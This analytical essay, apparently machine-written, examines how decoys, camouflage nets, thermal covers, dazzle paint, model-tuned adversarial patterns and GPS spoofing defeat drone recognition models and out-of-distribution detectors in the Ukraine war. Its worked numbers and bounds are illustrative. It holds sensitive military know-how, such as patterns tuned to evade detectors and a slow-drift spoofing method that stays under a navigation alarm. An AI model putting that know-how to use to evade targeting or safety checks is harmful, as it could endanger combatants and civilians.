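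Russia also uses inflatable decoys, and Russian media reported that it bought at least 48 million roubles' worth in 2021. The Telegraph's journalists later found Chinese mock-ups on online marketplaces, including aircraft for as little as a few hundred dollars. Since the full-scale invasion, Russia has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under a customs code that makers of military inflatables use. But the code also covers sports and tourism equipment, so nobody can tell from that sum how many of the goods were decoys.

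*Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, 2 December 2026) describes a dummy of the Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher, that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found in plain view at a Russian position. According to the brigade, Russian troops place such dummies close to working equipment that is much better hidden. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for its source and may find the dummy first. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a second case in which Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a separate shelter nearby.

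The mannequins are the case most directly connected with machine recognition. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (8 November 2026) described footage from the Telegram channel Exilenova+ of dummies in military gear beside roads in occupied territory. The dummies imitate mobile fire teams, the small air defence groups that Russia posts along supply routes to shoot down Ukrainian drones. The channel's analysts said they were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. *Russians Have Begun Placing Soldier Mannequins in the Temporarily Occupied Territories*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), also describes them as a distraction for drones with machine vision. That purpose is an inference from the footage, and Militarnyi does not report any drone attacking a mannequin.

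### Decoy drones

The most numerous decoys are unarmed drones meant to fly alongside Russia's Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that carries about 50 kilograms of explosives. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the Associated Press that Russia planned the decoys in late 2022 under the code name Operation False Target (*Operation False Target*, 2024). By November 2024, the factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day.

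The two main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Maurin writes that both carry a Luneburg lens, which gives them a radar echo close enough to a Shahed's for air defence crews to treat them as a threat. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, described the lens to RBC-Ukraine (2024) as a 3D-printed ball wrapped in foil. Ihnat told the Associated Press that crews see a point with a speed, a direction and an altitude, and cannot identify the exact target in flight. One Ukrainian marksman said that soldiers learn what a drone was carrying only after shooting it down.

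Decoys made up more than half of the drones in late 2024, according to the Associated Press's sources. Russia launched 810 drones in the night before 7 September 2025, and President Zelenskyy said just over 400 of them were Shaheds (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy: Nearly half of drones in overnight Russian attack were decoys*). A month later, Ihnat gave the usual mix as 60% Shaheds and 40% decoys (Ukrinform, 2025, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). In December 2025, 3,065 of the 5,131 drones launched, or 60%, were strike drones, according to official Ukrainian figures collected by Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, estimated that Shaheds made up about 63% of 5,059 drones in February 2026 and 65% of 6,583 in April. Russia was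 still using Gerberas and Parodiyas in a 433-drone attack that ended on 1 November 2026 (NV, 2026, *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered*).

Some decoys can do harm, so an interceptor used on one of them is not entirely wasted. Ihnat warned that Gerberas can carry explosives, and Anokhin notes that some decoys have small warheads and that decoys also film what they fly over. The Associated Press describes one with a live camera that relays the position of Ukrainian air defences to Russia.

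### What fooled people might not fool a model

The decoys shown to work in these accounts fooled people: analysts watching blurred video, drone operators looking for a gun, and crews at radar screens. None of the accounts includes the output of a recognition model. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to claim more, says that the fake radio call fooled humans and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

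A decoy's success against people is some evidence that it will fool models, but people and models can fail for different reasons. The dummy Kozerog exploits the way a person searches. An operator under pressure may stop at the first launcher in view, whereas software that labels every object in a picture does not stop there. The software may still miss the hidden launcher, and the OOD detector will then miss it too, because it scores only the objects the model has detected.

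Mannequins may fool a model more easily than a person. Someone who watches a group of them for a minute will probably notice that none of them moves, which a model that classifies single images cannot detect. But a network may detect small differences in texture or heat that people overlook, so a decoy that fools every human analyst could still fail against a machine. Finding out which is easier to fool would require testing a model and a human on the same recordings of real and false targets.

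### Why a good decoy passes the detector

A decoy's maker tries to make it look the same to the sensor as the real targets in the training data. If the maker succeeds, the decoy is in-distribution, and an out-of-distribution detector that works as designed accepts it. In the benchmarks' terms, a decoy is a semantic shift because a false launcher is a new kind of object, but its maker keeps the change in appearance as small as possible. By contrast, OpenOOD's unfamiliar photographs of bottles and house numbers come from data sets that were not designed to resemble the familiar classes.

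The size of the remaining difference limits what any detector can do. Let $R$ be the distribution of what a sensor records from real targets, and $Q$ the distribution of what it records from decoys. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in the probabilities they give to any set $A$ of recordings:

$$\mathrm{TV}(R,Q)=\sup_{A}\,\big|R(A)-Q(A)\big|.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector with familiarity score $S$ and threshold $\tau$ flags every recording in the set $F=\{x: S(x)<\tau\}$. Since $F$ is one of the sets $A$, the gap on it cannot be larger than the largest gap, so $Q(F)-R(F)\le \mathrm{TV}(R,Q)$. Therefore

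$$\underbrace{Q(F)}_{\text{flag rate on decoys}}\;\le\;\underbrace{R(F)}_{\text{flag rate on real targets}}+\;\mathrm{TV}(R,Q).$$

If the detector flags 5% of real targets and the distance is 0.2, it flags at most 25% of decoys, so at least 75% of decoys pass.

An invented example shows where the 0.2 might come from. Suppose a thermal imager shows a truck's engine as bright, faint or not visible, and nothing else in the picture differs between real trucks and decoys.

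| Engine in the thermal image | Real trucks | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 70% | 50% |
| Faint | 25% | 25% |
| Not visible | 5% | 25% |

The largest gap is 20 percentage points, for example on images with no visible engine. A detector that flags those images catches 25% of decoys and wrongly flags 5% of real targets, which is the limit for that false-alarm rate. A detector that flags the 5% of images with the strangest backgrounds catches only 5% of decoys, because decoys and real targets have the same backgrounds. The distance sets only an upper limit on detection, so even a crude decoy at a distance of 0.9 can pass a detector whose score ignores the features that distinguish it from a real target.

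The same limit has come up in disputes over whether software can recognise machine-written text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews the inequality, which in that setting limits how far a detector's success rate can exceed its rate of false accusations. Equivalently, the two error rates of any test add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$. This is known as Le Cam's lemma, which *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies to generated images. In the truck example, the best detector wrongly flags 5% of real trucks and misses 75% of decoys, so its error rates add up to 80%.

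There is also a version for AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the limit

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

and constructs a case that reaches it. With a distance of 0.2, no detector can exceed 68% at separating real targets from decoys. The same detector may score 95% on a benchmark of new object classes without any contradiction, because the distance between trucks and house numbers is close to 1.

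These limits do not depend on how the detector works, so they also apply to a human who sees the same image and has no other information. A halt trigger that passes a drone's thermal image to an operator helps against a good decoy only if the operator knows something more, such as what a second sensor recorded or where the enemy's launchers were an hour earlier.

Processing the picture cannot increase the distance either. For any set $B$ of feature values that a network computes, there is a corresponding set of images whose features fall in $B$, so a gap between the features is also a gap between the images. But processing can reduce the distance. Low-resolution video, for example, blurs away the wood grain of a decoy Patriot. A network trained to tell trucks from tanks may also lose the difference between a truck and a copy of one, since its training doesn't reward preserving it.

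In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism of detectors built on such networks. Some detectors measure distance from the training features, like the Mahalanobis score, and others measure uncertainty, like the maximum softmax probability. Neither quantity is the same as being out of distribution, and Li and colleagues find that bigger models and more data do not fix the problem for either kind of detector. A convincing decoy truck could evade both kinds, because it may lie close to the average truck in feature space and get a confident label.

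For the damaged tank, the distance may be almost zero, because it is a real tank and a model that labels it "tank" is right. The class list has no entry for a tank that can no longer fire, so the drone can destroy a wreck even when the model and its detector make no errors.

### Forty decoys in a wave of a hundred

Decoys also change how often a label is right, just as the share of civilian trucks did on the supply road. Take a wave of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, the mix that Ihnat described. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of the armed drones as threats and also accepts 80% of the decoys. These rates require a distance of at least 0.15 between the two kinds of recording. The defenders engage every drone that the classifier accepts:

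$$60\times0.95+40\times0.80=57+32=89.$$

Of the 89 engagements, 32 are against decoys, or 36%. No single input need look unusual, so an OOD detector could accept all 89. With a decoy share $q$, the wasted share is

$$\frac{0.80\,q}{0.95\,(1-q)+0.80\,q}.$$

The attacker chooses $q$ and can change it every night. Anokhin reports that strike drones can make up 80% of a small, targeted attack but usually make up a smaller share of a mass attack. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, 300 of the 653 drones were strike drones. The results below assume that the classifier's two acceptance rates stay the same.

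| Wave | Share of decoys | Share of engagements against decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Small, targeted attack | 20% | 17% |
| Average for late 2025 | 40% | 36% |
| 5–6 December 2025 | 54% | 50% |

Without a classifier, the defenders would engage all 100 drones in the original wave and waste 40 shots on decoys. The classifier saves eight of those shots but lets three armed drones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a shot costs. Maurin prices a decoy drone at under $10,000, a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500. If each engagement takes one interceptor, the 32 shots still wasted cost $80,000 with Stings and $16 million with missiles at $500,000 apiece. The 32 decoys cost the attacker at most $320,000. The defender therefore loses at least 50 times as much as the attacker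 when using missiles, but may lose less than the attacker when using Stings.

The interceptor's price also determines whether to shoot at drones that the classifier rejects. Three of these 11 drones are armed and eight are decoys, so a rejected drone still has a 27% chance of being armed. If an interceptor always hits, shooting is worthwhile when the expected damage from an armed drone exceeds the interceptor's price divided by 0.27, which is about $9,200 for a Sting and $1.8 million for the missile. Most things an armed Shahed might hit are worth more than $9,200, so a defender with enough Stings could shoot at everything. The Associated Press found that Ukraine was already doing so in 2024 because it could not risk letting an armed drone through. Cheap interceptors make the classifier's mistakes matter less, though crews, launch sites and time remain limited.

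The strike figures don't clearly show how much the decoys help the armed drones beside them. In the attack of 5–6 December, 20% of the strike drones hit something, compared with 29% over the whole month, whereas one would expect a higher rate if more decoys meant more hits. But Anokhin explains that the drones in the largest attacks often fly deep into Ukraine and mainly serve to exhaust its defences before more expensive missiles arrive. Such an attack can still succeed as a whole when its drones have a low hit rate.

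### What gives a cheap decoy away

The bound leaves room to tell decoys from real targets, because most decoys are cheap and cheap copies differ from the original in some way. An inflatable without a heater has a cold engine, a mannequin does not move, and a reflector tuned to imitate a vehicle on radar still looks like a reflector to a camera. Maurin's prices suggest why these differences persist. A decoy that matched a Shahed in every respect would cost about as much as the Shahed itself, which the Associated Press's source estimated at $50,000.

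Defenders can exploit these differences by observing for longer or using another sensor. Ihnat said in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones* that crews cannot tell a decoy from a Shahed at first, but can do so later by sound or sight. The total variation distance in the bound is at least as large for a recording that combines radar, sound and video as for radar alone, and is often much larger.

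Repeated looks help in the same way if they are independent. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that for $n$ independent samples from distributions at distance $\delta$, the combined distance is at least

$$1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2},$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. At $\delta=0.2$, a hundred samples guarantee a distance of 0.73. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the invented trucks need fewer. Suppose a drone takes ten independent thermal images of each truck and flags it if the engine is invisible in at least two. It then flags 76% of the decoys and 9% of the real trucks, against 25% and 5% from a single image.

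Frames from a single pass are not independent, however, and a decoy with a working heater will probably show a warm engine in all of them. A second pass at night or from the other side, or a different type of sensor, provides more evidence, but each takes time that an attack drone on its final approach may not have. Militarnyi lists this extra checking as one of the benefits to Russia of Chinese inflatables, and Talanov described the same burden.

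Engineers can also train a model to recognise known decoys as a separate class. Maurin accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake signature, so a decoy may work only during a "window of first exposure", whose length depends on the retraining lag. Training can compensate for a detector that uses the wrong features. In the truck example, it could raise the detection rate from the 5% of the detector that uses backgrounds to the full 25%. Detecting more decoys from the same thermal image would mean flagging more real trucks, because the bound applies to trained classifiers as well as OOD detectors.

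A decoy class also gives the enemy a new label to exploit. If a drone ignores launchers that look inflatable, the crew of a real launcher has a reason to make theirs look inflatable. The disguise can be inexact, as long as the fabric or paint makes the model classify the launcher as a decoy.

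## Camouflage, thermal masking and dazzle paint

A crew can keep a recognition model from identifying a real truck in two ways. They can park it under a net at the edge of a wood, where it may blend into the background so that the model detects nothing. Or they can paint it with zebra stripes, which leave it obvious on an open road but may cause the model to mislabel it. An OOD detector can flag the striped truck because the model has detected an object to score, but it usually misses the truck under the net.

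### Vehicles the model never reports

The classifiers in the earlier examples received pictures already cropped to a single vehicle. A drone films a whole landscape, so its software first has to find the vehicles. An object-detection model both finds and classifies objects. It draws a box around each object it recognises, gives the box a label and a confidence score, and then discards boxes that score below a threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that engineers usually set this threshold where the model performs best on familiar test images. The model may label an unknown object as a known class or fail to detect it.

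OOD detectors for such models generally score the boxes, so the chance of a flag is a product:

$$P(\text{flag})=P(\text{box})\times P(\text{flag}\mid\text{box}).$$

Suppose the model draws a box around the truck in 20% of images of netted trucks, and the OOD detector flags 90% of those boxes. Then only 18% of the images produce a flag. A laboratory test of the same detector on cropped pictures of the trucks would give 90%, because every truck has already been located.

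In the images without a box, there is no attack for a halt trigger to stop. The drone flies past and its operator loses a target. But hiding trucks also changes the mix of vehicles that remain visible, and RFE/RL notes that Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads shared by military and civilian traffic. The earlier model labelled 95% of military trucks and 5% of civilian trucks as military. If there are 50 of each and nets hide 45 of the military ones, the model labels an average of 4.75 of the five remaining military trucks as military, along with 2.5 of the 50 civilian trucks. The share of its "military" labels that are right falls from 95% to 66%, although the visible trucks look the same as before.

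Training can make a model report more unfamiliar objects. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes VOS, a method meant mainly to ensure that whatever the model reports belongs to a familiar class. A model trained with VOS on driving scenes also drew 25% more boxes around unfamiliar objects than a standard model. Nobody had tried to hide those objects, so the gain may not carry over to a truck under a camouflage net. Engineers could also get more boxes by lowering the confidence threshold, but many of the extra boxes would contain bushes and shadows.

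Scoring the whole image instead of the bounding boxes helps little against a good camouflage net, because the net makes the scene look like woodland without a truck. The limit on detecting decoys applies here too, with ordinary woodland in place of the real targets. The more closely netted scenes resemble ordinary woodland, the fewer of them any detector can flag without also flagging empty woods.

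### Nets and branches in front of a camera

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, measured how much ordinary camouflage harms an object-detection model. They took GroundingDINO, which already had general training on large image collections, and trained it further on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 classes.

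The test used 303 web photographs of vehicles under real camouflage. Of these, 93 showed foliage, 141 nets and 69 multi-spectral covers, which armies use against thermal imagers and other sensors as well as cameras. The researchers could find camouflaged examples of only seven of the 15 classes, among them the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks and the PzH 2000 howitzer. The comparison set had 190 photographs of the same seven classes without camouflage.

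The score was mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a model for both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. A box $A$ counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps sufficiently with the true box $B$. The measure of overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

To score a class, one ranks the model's boxes from most to least confident and records the precision each time a box finds another real vehicle. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. If there are two Leopards and the model draws three boxes, of which the first and third are correct, precision is 1 at the first Leopard and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. A vehicle the model never finds contributes zero. The mAP averages this figure over all classes and over ten overlap requirements, from 0.50 to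 0.95. Stein and colleagues report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

Camouflage cut the score from 86.6 to 56.8, as the first row of the table shows. The other rows show the results of adding artificially altered pictures to the training data. All figures are averages of three training runs.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
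| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars drawn over some | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage added by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, after training on real camouflage | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

The model's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, so a fall of 30 points does not mean that it failed to detect 30% of them. Most photographs were close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles were generally easy to see, and six of the seven classes have a turret, a barrel and tracks. How serious such a mistake is depends on who uses the vehicles. In Ukraine, mistaking a Leopard 2 for an American Abrams would make little difference, since the same army uses both, but mistaking either for a Russian T-90 could lead Ukrainian forces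 to attack their own tank.

Foliage and nets reduced recognition the most, an effect Stein and colleagues attribute to the breaking up of a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral covers change the surface but leave most of the shape. However, the photographs of these covers showed only four of the seven classes, and there is no uncamouflaged score for those four alone, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the cover.

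Nobody had tuned this camouflage to the model, so an opponent could cause a comparable loss with equipment that armies already own and no knowledge of the software. The experiment did not include an OOD detector, so it is unknown what share of the wrong labels a halt trigger would have caught. Such a detector would at least have had bounding boxes to score in most pictures, because the vehicles were visible.

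### Training on camouflage that nobody photographed

Camouflaged military vehicles are hard to photograph in large numbers, so Stein and colleagues had two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, add camouflage to the training photographs. They described the camouflage in words and gave the models no examples (zero-shot editing). The best mixture contained one altered picture for every three real ones. With Qwen's edits, this mixture raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles.

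Some of that gain did not depend on realistic leaves. Plain black bars across the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, presumably because they taught the model to recognise a vehicle from the parts left visible. Flux did no better than the bars overall. According to the researchers, it followed the instructions less closely than Qwen and produced less realistic camouflage.

On multi-spectral covers, training with Qwen's zero-shot pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. The standard deviations over the three runs were 2.6 and 4.6 points, so the difference could be chance. Flux's pictures and black bars on a quarter of the training pictures also lowered the score, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. But black bars on half of the training pictures raised the score to 77.3. Stein and colleagues suggest that image editors were trained on many pictures of nets and branches but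 few of multi-spectral covers, so they cannot draw these from a description.

After the researchers trained Qwen on only fourteen real examples, its pictures raised the multi-spectral score to 76.5, and to 79.8 when those pictures made up half of the training data. However, with equal shares of real and altered pictures, the score on all camouflage was 64.9, below the 69.9 from zero-shot editing. A defender who prepares for one type of camouflage may therefore do worse against others. Generated pictures seem most useful against camouflage that is already common online, but at first there will be few or no photographs of an opponent's new camouflage.

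### What a thermal cover changes

The multi-spectral scores come from ordinary photographs and say nothing about how well the covers hide heat. The infrared radiation that a thermal imager records reaches it from a surface in two parts. The surface emits some because of its own temperature and reflects the rest from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total is roughly

$$M=\varepsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_s^4,$$

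where $T$ is the temperature of the surface in kelvins, $T_s$ is the temperature of whatever it reflects, and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The emissivity $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface emits. It is above 0.9 for most paint, soil and leaves, and much lower for bare metal. The imager displays $M$ as an apparent temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same radiation. Real imagers respond only to part of the infrared range, so the fourth power is an approximation.

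A cover can reduce the radiation from a hot engine by lowering the surface temperature $T$ or the emissivity $\varepsilon$. A cover that hangs clear of the engine stays closer to the temperature of the air, and a metallic coating lowers the emissivity. The heat still has to escape, and hot exhaust or warm air at the edge of the cover can show where the engine is.

An invented example shows how a cover can also give a truck away. A drone looks down on a truck whose engine deck is at 50 °C, on ground at 15 °C. The deck and the ground have an emissivity of 0.95, and a coated cover has 0.5. The surfaces face the sky, which radiates like a surface at −23 °C when clear and 10 °C when overcast. The formula gives these apparent temperatures:

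| Surface | Clear sky | Overcast sky |
|---|---|---|
| Ground at 15 °C | 13 °C | 15 °C |
| Bare engine deck at 50 °C | 47 °C | 48 °C |
| Cover lying on the hot deck, at 50 °C | 20 °C | 32 °C |
| Cover after the engine has cooled, at 15 °C | −2 °C | 13 °C |

Under a clear sky, the cover reduces the contrast between the hot deck and the ground from 34 degrees to 7. Once the engine has cooled, the same cover looks 15 degrees colder than the ground, because the coating roughly halves the radiation the cover emits and reflected radiation from the cold sky only partly replaces it. The cover then appears on the screen as a dark, truck-sized patch. Under cloud, it hides the cold truck well but leaves the hot one looking 17 degrees warmer than the ground.

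Even a cover without a metallic coating can be too cold. On a clear night, thin fabric quickly loses heat to the sky and may become colder than the air, while the soil beside it still holds some of the day's warmth. A crew therefore has to match the cover to the weather, the hour and the time since the truck last moved. How cold the cover looks also depends on the drone's angle, because the sides reflect more of the ground and less of the sky than the top does.

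If a truck's thermal cover closely matches the background, the model may not detect the truck. A poor match leaves a cold rectangle that looks like neither open ground nor a truck with a warm engine. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might flag the rectangle if the model reports it at all, and a human would probably find it suspicious. A model trained to ignore inflatable decoys might also ignore a covered truck, since neither shows a warm engine.

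### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres all over their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) explains the tyres as a defence against missiles that compare sensor images with stored pictures of the target. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use infrared imaging in the last part of their flight. Others thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

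At an event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer-vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, transcript, 2024). She added that if engineers spent six months teaching a model about tyres, the enemy could lay something else on the wings the next day.

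The War Zone treated Moore's remark as confirmation of what the tyres were for. Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, was more careful, calling defeating AI the "presumed" purpose in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Neither official gave a test result. Moore was also speaking about vision models in general, and a missile that matches stored pictures may work differently from a neural network. Her remark is reasonable evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but it does not show that they ever saved a bomber.

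The tyres might work because of how a network learns to recognise aircraft. Geert De Cubber told RFE/RL that it learns for itself which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. It may not rely on the outline of the wings, which the tyres leave mostly intact. If it relies instead on the smooth grey surface between the edges, the tyres cover the feature it uses.

### Stripes on trucks

The painted trucks appeared in late May 2026. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified them as Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks with at least two patterns, zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like design. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised bold geometric patterns for ships that made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's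 course and speed. A neural network that labels trucks does not estimate speed in that way, so dazzle's record at sea is poor evidence for or against its use on roads.

The modern argument concerns training data. Todd Humphreys started the discussion in June when he remarked that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". He expanded on this in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published by his own Radionavigation Lab. Vision models are brittle because they often depend on very specific features, which the paint obscures. Humphreys expects any one pattern to stop working soon. He told RFE/RL that engineers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain the model, after which the Russians could change the paint.

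Striped paint may keep a model from reporting a truck in plain view. Newdick suggests that the paint may leave the model's confidence too low for an attack, and a model that discards boxes below its confidence threshold would then report nothing, as if the truck were under a net. If the model does report the truck, the OOD detector may flag it even when the label is right, which gives an opponent a second reason to use strange paint.

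Several experts doubt that the paint helps much, mainly because drones often carry thermal imagers as well. Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that Defense Express thinks a painted pattern would not affect thermal imagers at all. That is probably right at night, but in strong sunlight dark stripes absorb more heat than white ones, so the pattern might also show faintly in the infrared.

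The effect of striped paint depends on how the recognition software combines its sensors, as Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, points out in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article. Suppose the camera alone recognises 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, while the thermal imager recognises 80% of both, and their errors are independent. If either sensor is enough for the software to report a truck, the paint lowers recognition only from 98% to 88%. If both sensors must agree, recognition falls from 72% to 32%. Requiring agreement is a sensible protection against decoys and civilian look-alikes, but it allows a disguise to succeed by defeating only one sensor.

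The paint also makes the trucks easier for people to see. Humphreys says that a human can easily detect the disguise, and Newdick concludes that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera. Whether anyone is watching depends on how the drones operate. An operator who watches one video feed will notice a zebra-striped truck at once. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet drone's software could let one person oversee several drones, and that person may look only at what the software flags.

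Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes because, as Newdick notes, nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, warns in the France 24 article that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle. Retraining drones to catch striped military trucks could therefore lead them to attack civilian vehicles.

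None of these experts cites a measurement. One Russian blogger who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern software, but added that only combat would show whether it works. Comparing losses of striped and plain trucks could settle the question if both kinds used the same roads at the same hours.

### Patterns tuned to a model

The nets, tyres and stripes were made without access to the enemy's software. Researchers have also tested camouflage tuned by computer to a particular model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared tuned and untuned versions on the same pictures. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the study.

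The altered vehicles appear in two sets of photographs. LINZ contains aerial pictures of cars in New Zealand, and COCO contains everyday scenes with many kinds of vehicle. The untuned version made each vehicle resemble either its immediate surroundings or something common in such a scene, such as grass or a building. The tuned version kept that appearance but was also meant to make a specific object-detection model, Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, treat the vehicle as background. The table gives average precision with an overlap requirement of only 0.50, averaged over the two choices of what the vehicle should resemble.

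| Photographs | Model | Unaltered | Blended, not tuned | Blended and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ (aerial) | Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 84.8 | 22.9 |
| LINZ (aerial) | ViTDet | 97.8 | 69.1 | 12.4 |
| COCO (everyday) | Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 66.2 | 15.8 |
| COCO (everyday) | ViTDet | 91.4 | 72.9 | 15.9 |

Blending alone lowered the models' scores by 14 to 29 points, and tuning raised the loss to between 70 and 85. Ordinary camouflage caused a 30-point loss in the TNO experiment, which is close to the upper end of the untuned range, but the similarity may be a coincidence. TNO used real camouflage, a stricter measure and a model that had to tell one armoured vehicle from another, whereas Fang and colleagues edited pictures and mainly tested whether the model could find the vehicle at all. Comparing results within Fang and colleagues' table is much safer, and there tuning made the loss three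 to six times as large.

An opponent would rarely know which model a drone uses, but the patterns also worked on models that Fang and colleagues had not tuned them for. Scores fell from between 86 and 98 to between 11 and 40. Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, did no better. On the aerial photographs, their accuracy in judging whether a vehicle was present fell from 96% to about 11%.

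There is little evidence from physical tests. Fang and colleagues projected 15 camouflaged images onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, in a nearly dark room, and photographed them with a phone placed close to the projector. Faster R-CNN detected none of the vehicles with enough confidence. A projector does not reproduce mud, sunlight or the view from another side, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint. RAND's printed patterns were also much less effective on a real Jeep than in edited images. Painting a real truck would therefore probably cause smaller losses than those in the table.

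Patterns are easier to print on clothing than to paint on a truck. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested patterned clothes on eight object-detection models, using simulated people in many poses. A pattern tuned to Faster R-CNN caused that model to miss 93% of the people, and the other seven missed between 40% and 96%. A pattern tuned to YOLOv8, a newer model, was less effective. YOLOv8 missed 67% of the people, and the others missed between 14% and 79%.

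Yan and colleagues give no miss rate for people in ordinary clothes. The rate must be low for Faster R-CNN, since it missed only about 2% of people in some older patterns tested for comparison. SSD, an older model, missed at least 25% with every pattern, so it probably misses many people in plain clothes too. The researchers also printed the Faster R-CNN pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone outdoors. They report that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed.

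In both studies, an attack succeeds when the model fails to report the target, so an OOD detector that scores only reported objects would have nothing to examine. The model may still have produced boxes for some of these targets below the reporting threshold. In the projector test on everyday scenes, Faster R-CNN gave some vehicles a confidence of up to 0.71, but the researchers discarded every box below 0.806. A weapon could send such boxes to the OOD detector or to the operator instead of deleting them. That would recover some hidden vehicles, but someone would have to check many more pictures of bushes.

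## Electronic warfare and the pace of countermeasures

Electronic warfare attacks radio signals, such as the link that carries a drone's video to its operator or the satellite signals that give the drone its position, whereas nets, tyres and paint change what a camera sees. Jamming covers a signal with stronger noise, and spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as real. An army can often change its jamming or spoofing by reprogramming a radio. Most of the evidence on how fast countermeasures change in Ukraine comes from electronic warfare.

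### Lost input and false input

The effect of jamming on a recognition model depends on where the model runs. A model on a ground computer receives video over the radio link. Jamming covers analogue video with snow and torn lines, and causes blocks, frozen frames or a blank screen in digital video. Such pictures differ from the training data much as ImageNet-C's noisy photographs do, so an OOD detector has a fair chance of flagging them. Simpler software can also flag them by counting missing frames or measuring the noise. A model on the drone gets its pictures straight from the camera, so jamming the link does not alter them.

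A jammed satellite navigation receiver reports that it has no position, but a spoofed one reports a wrong position, and the signal may look normal. The drone then flies to the wrong place and films real roads and vehicles there. The OOD detector may not flag any of the images, because each one resembles the training data, but the mix of vehicles has changed. If a spoofer diverts a drone from the front to a supply road, where most trucks are civilian, many more of the model's "military" labels will be wrong, as in the earlier example.

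A drone's software can compare the satellite position with an estimate from the drone's own motion sensors, which no radio signal can alter. That estimate drifts, so the software has to allow some difference between the two. If the limit grows by 2 metres for every second since the last trusted position, it is 120 metres after one minute, and a spoofed jump of a kilometre raises an alarm. If the spoofer instead shifts the position sideways by 1 metre per second, the difference never reaches the limit, and after ten minutes the drone is 600 metres off course.

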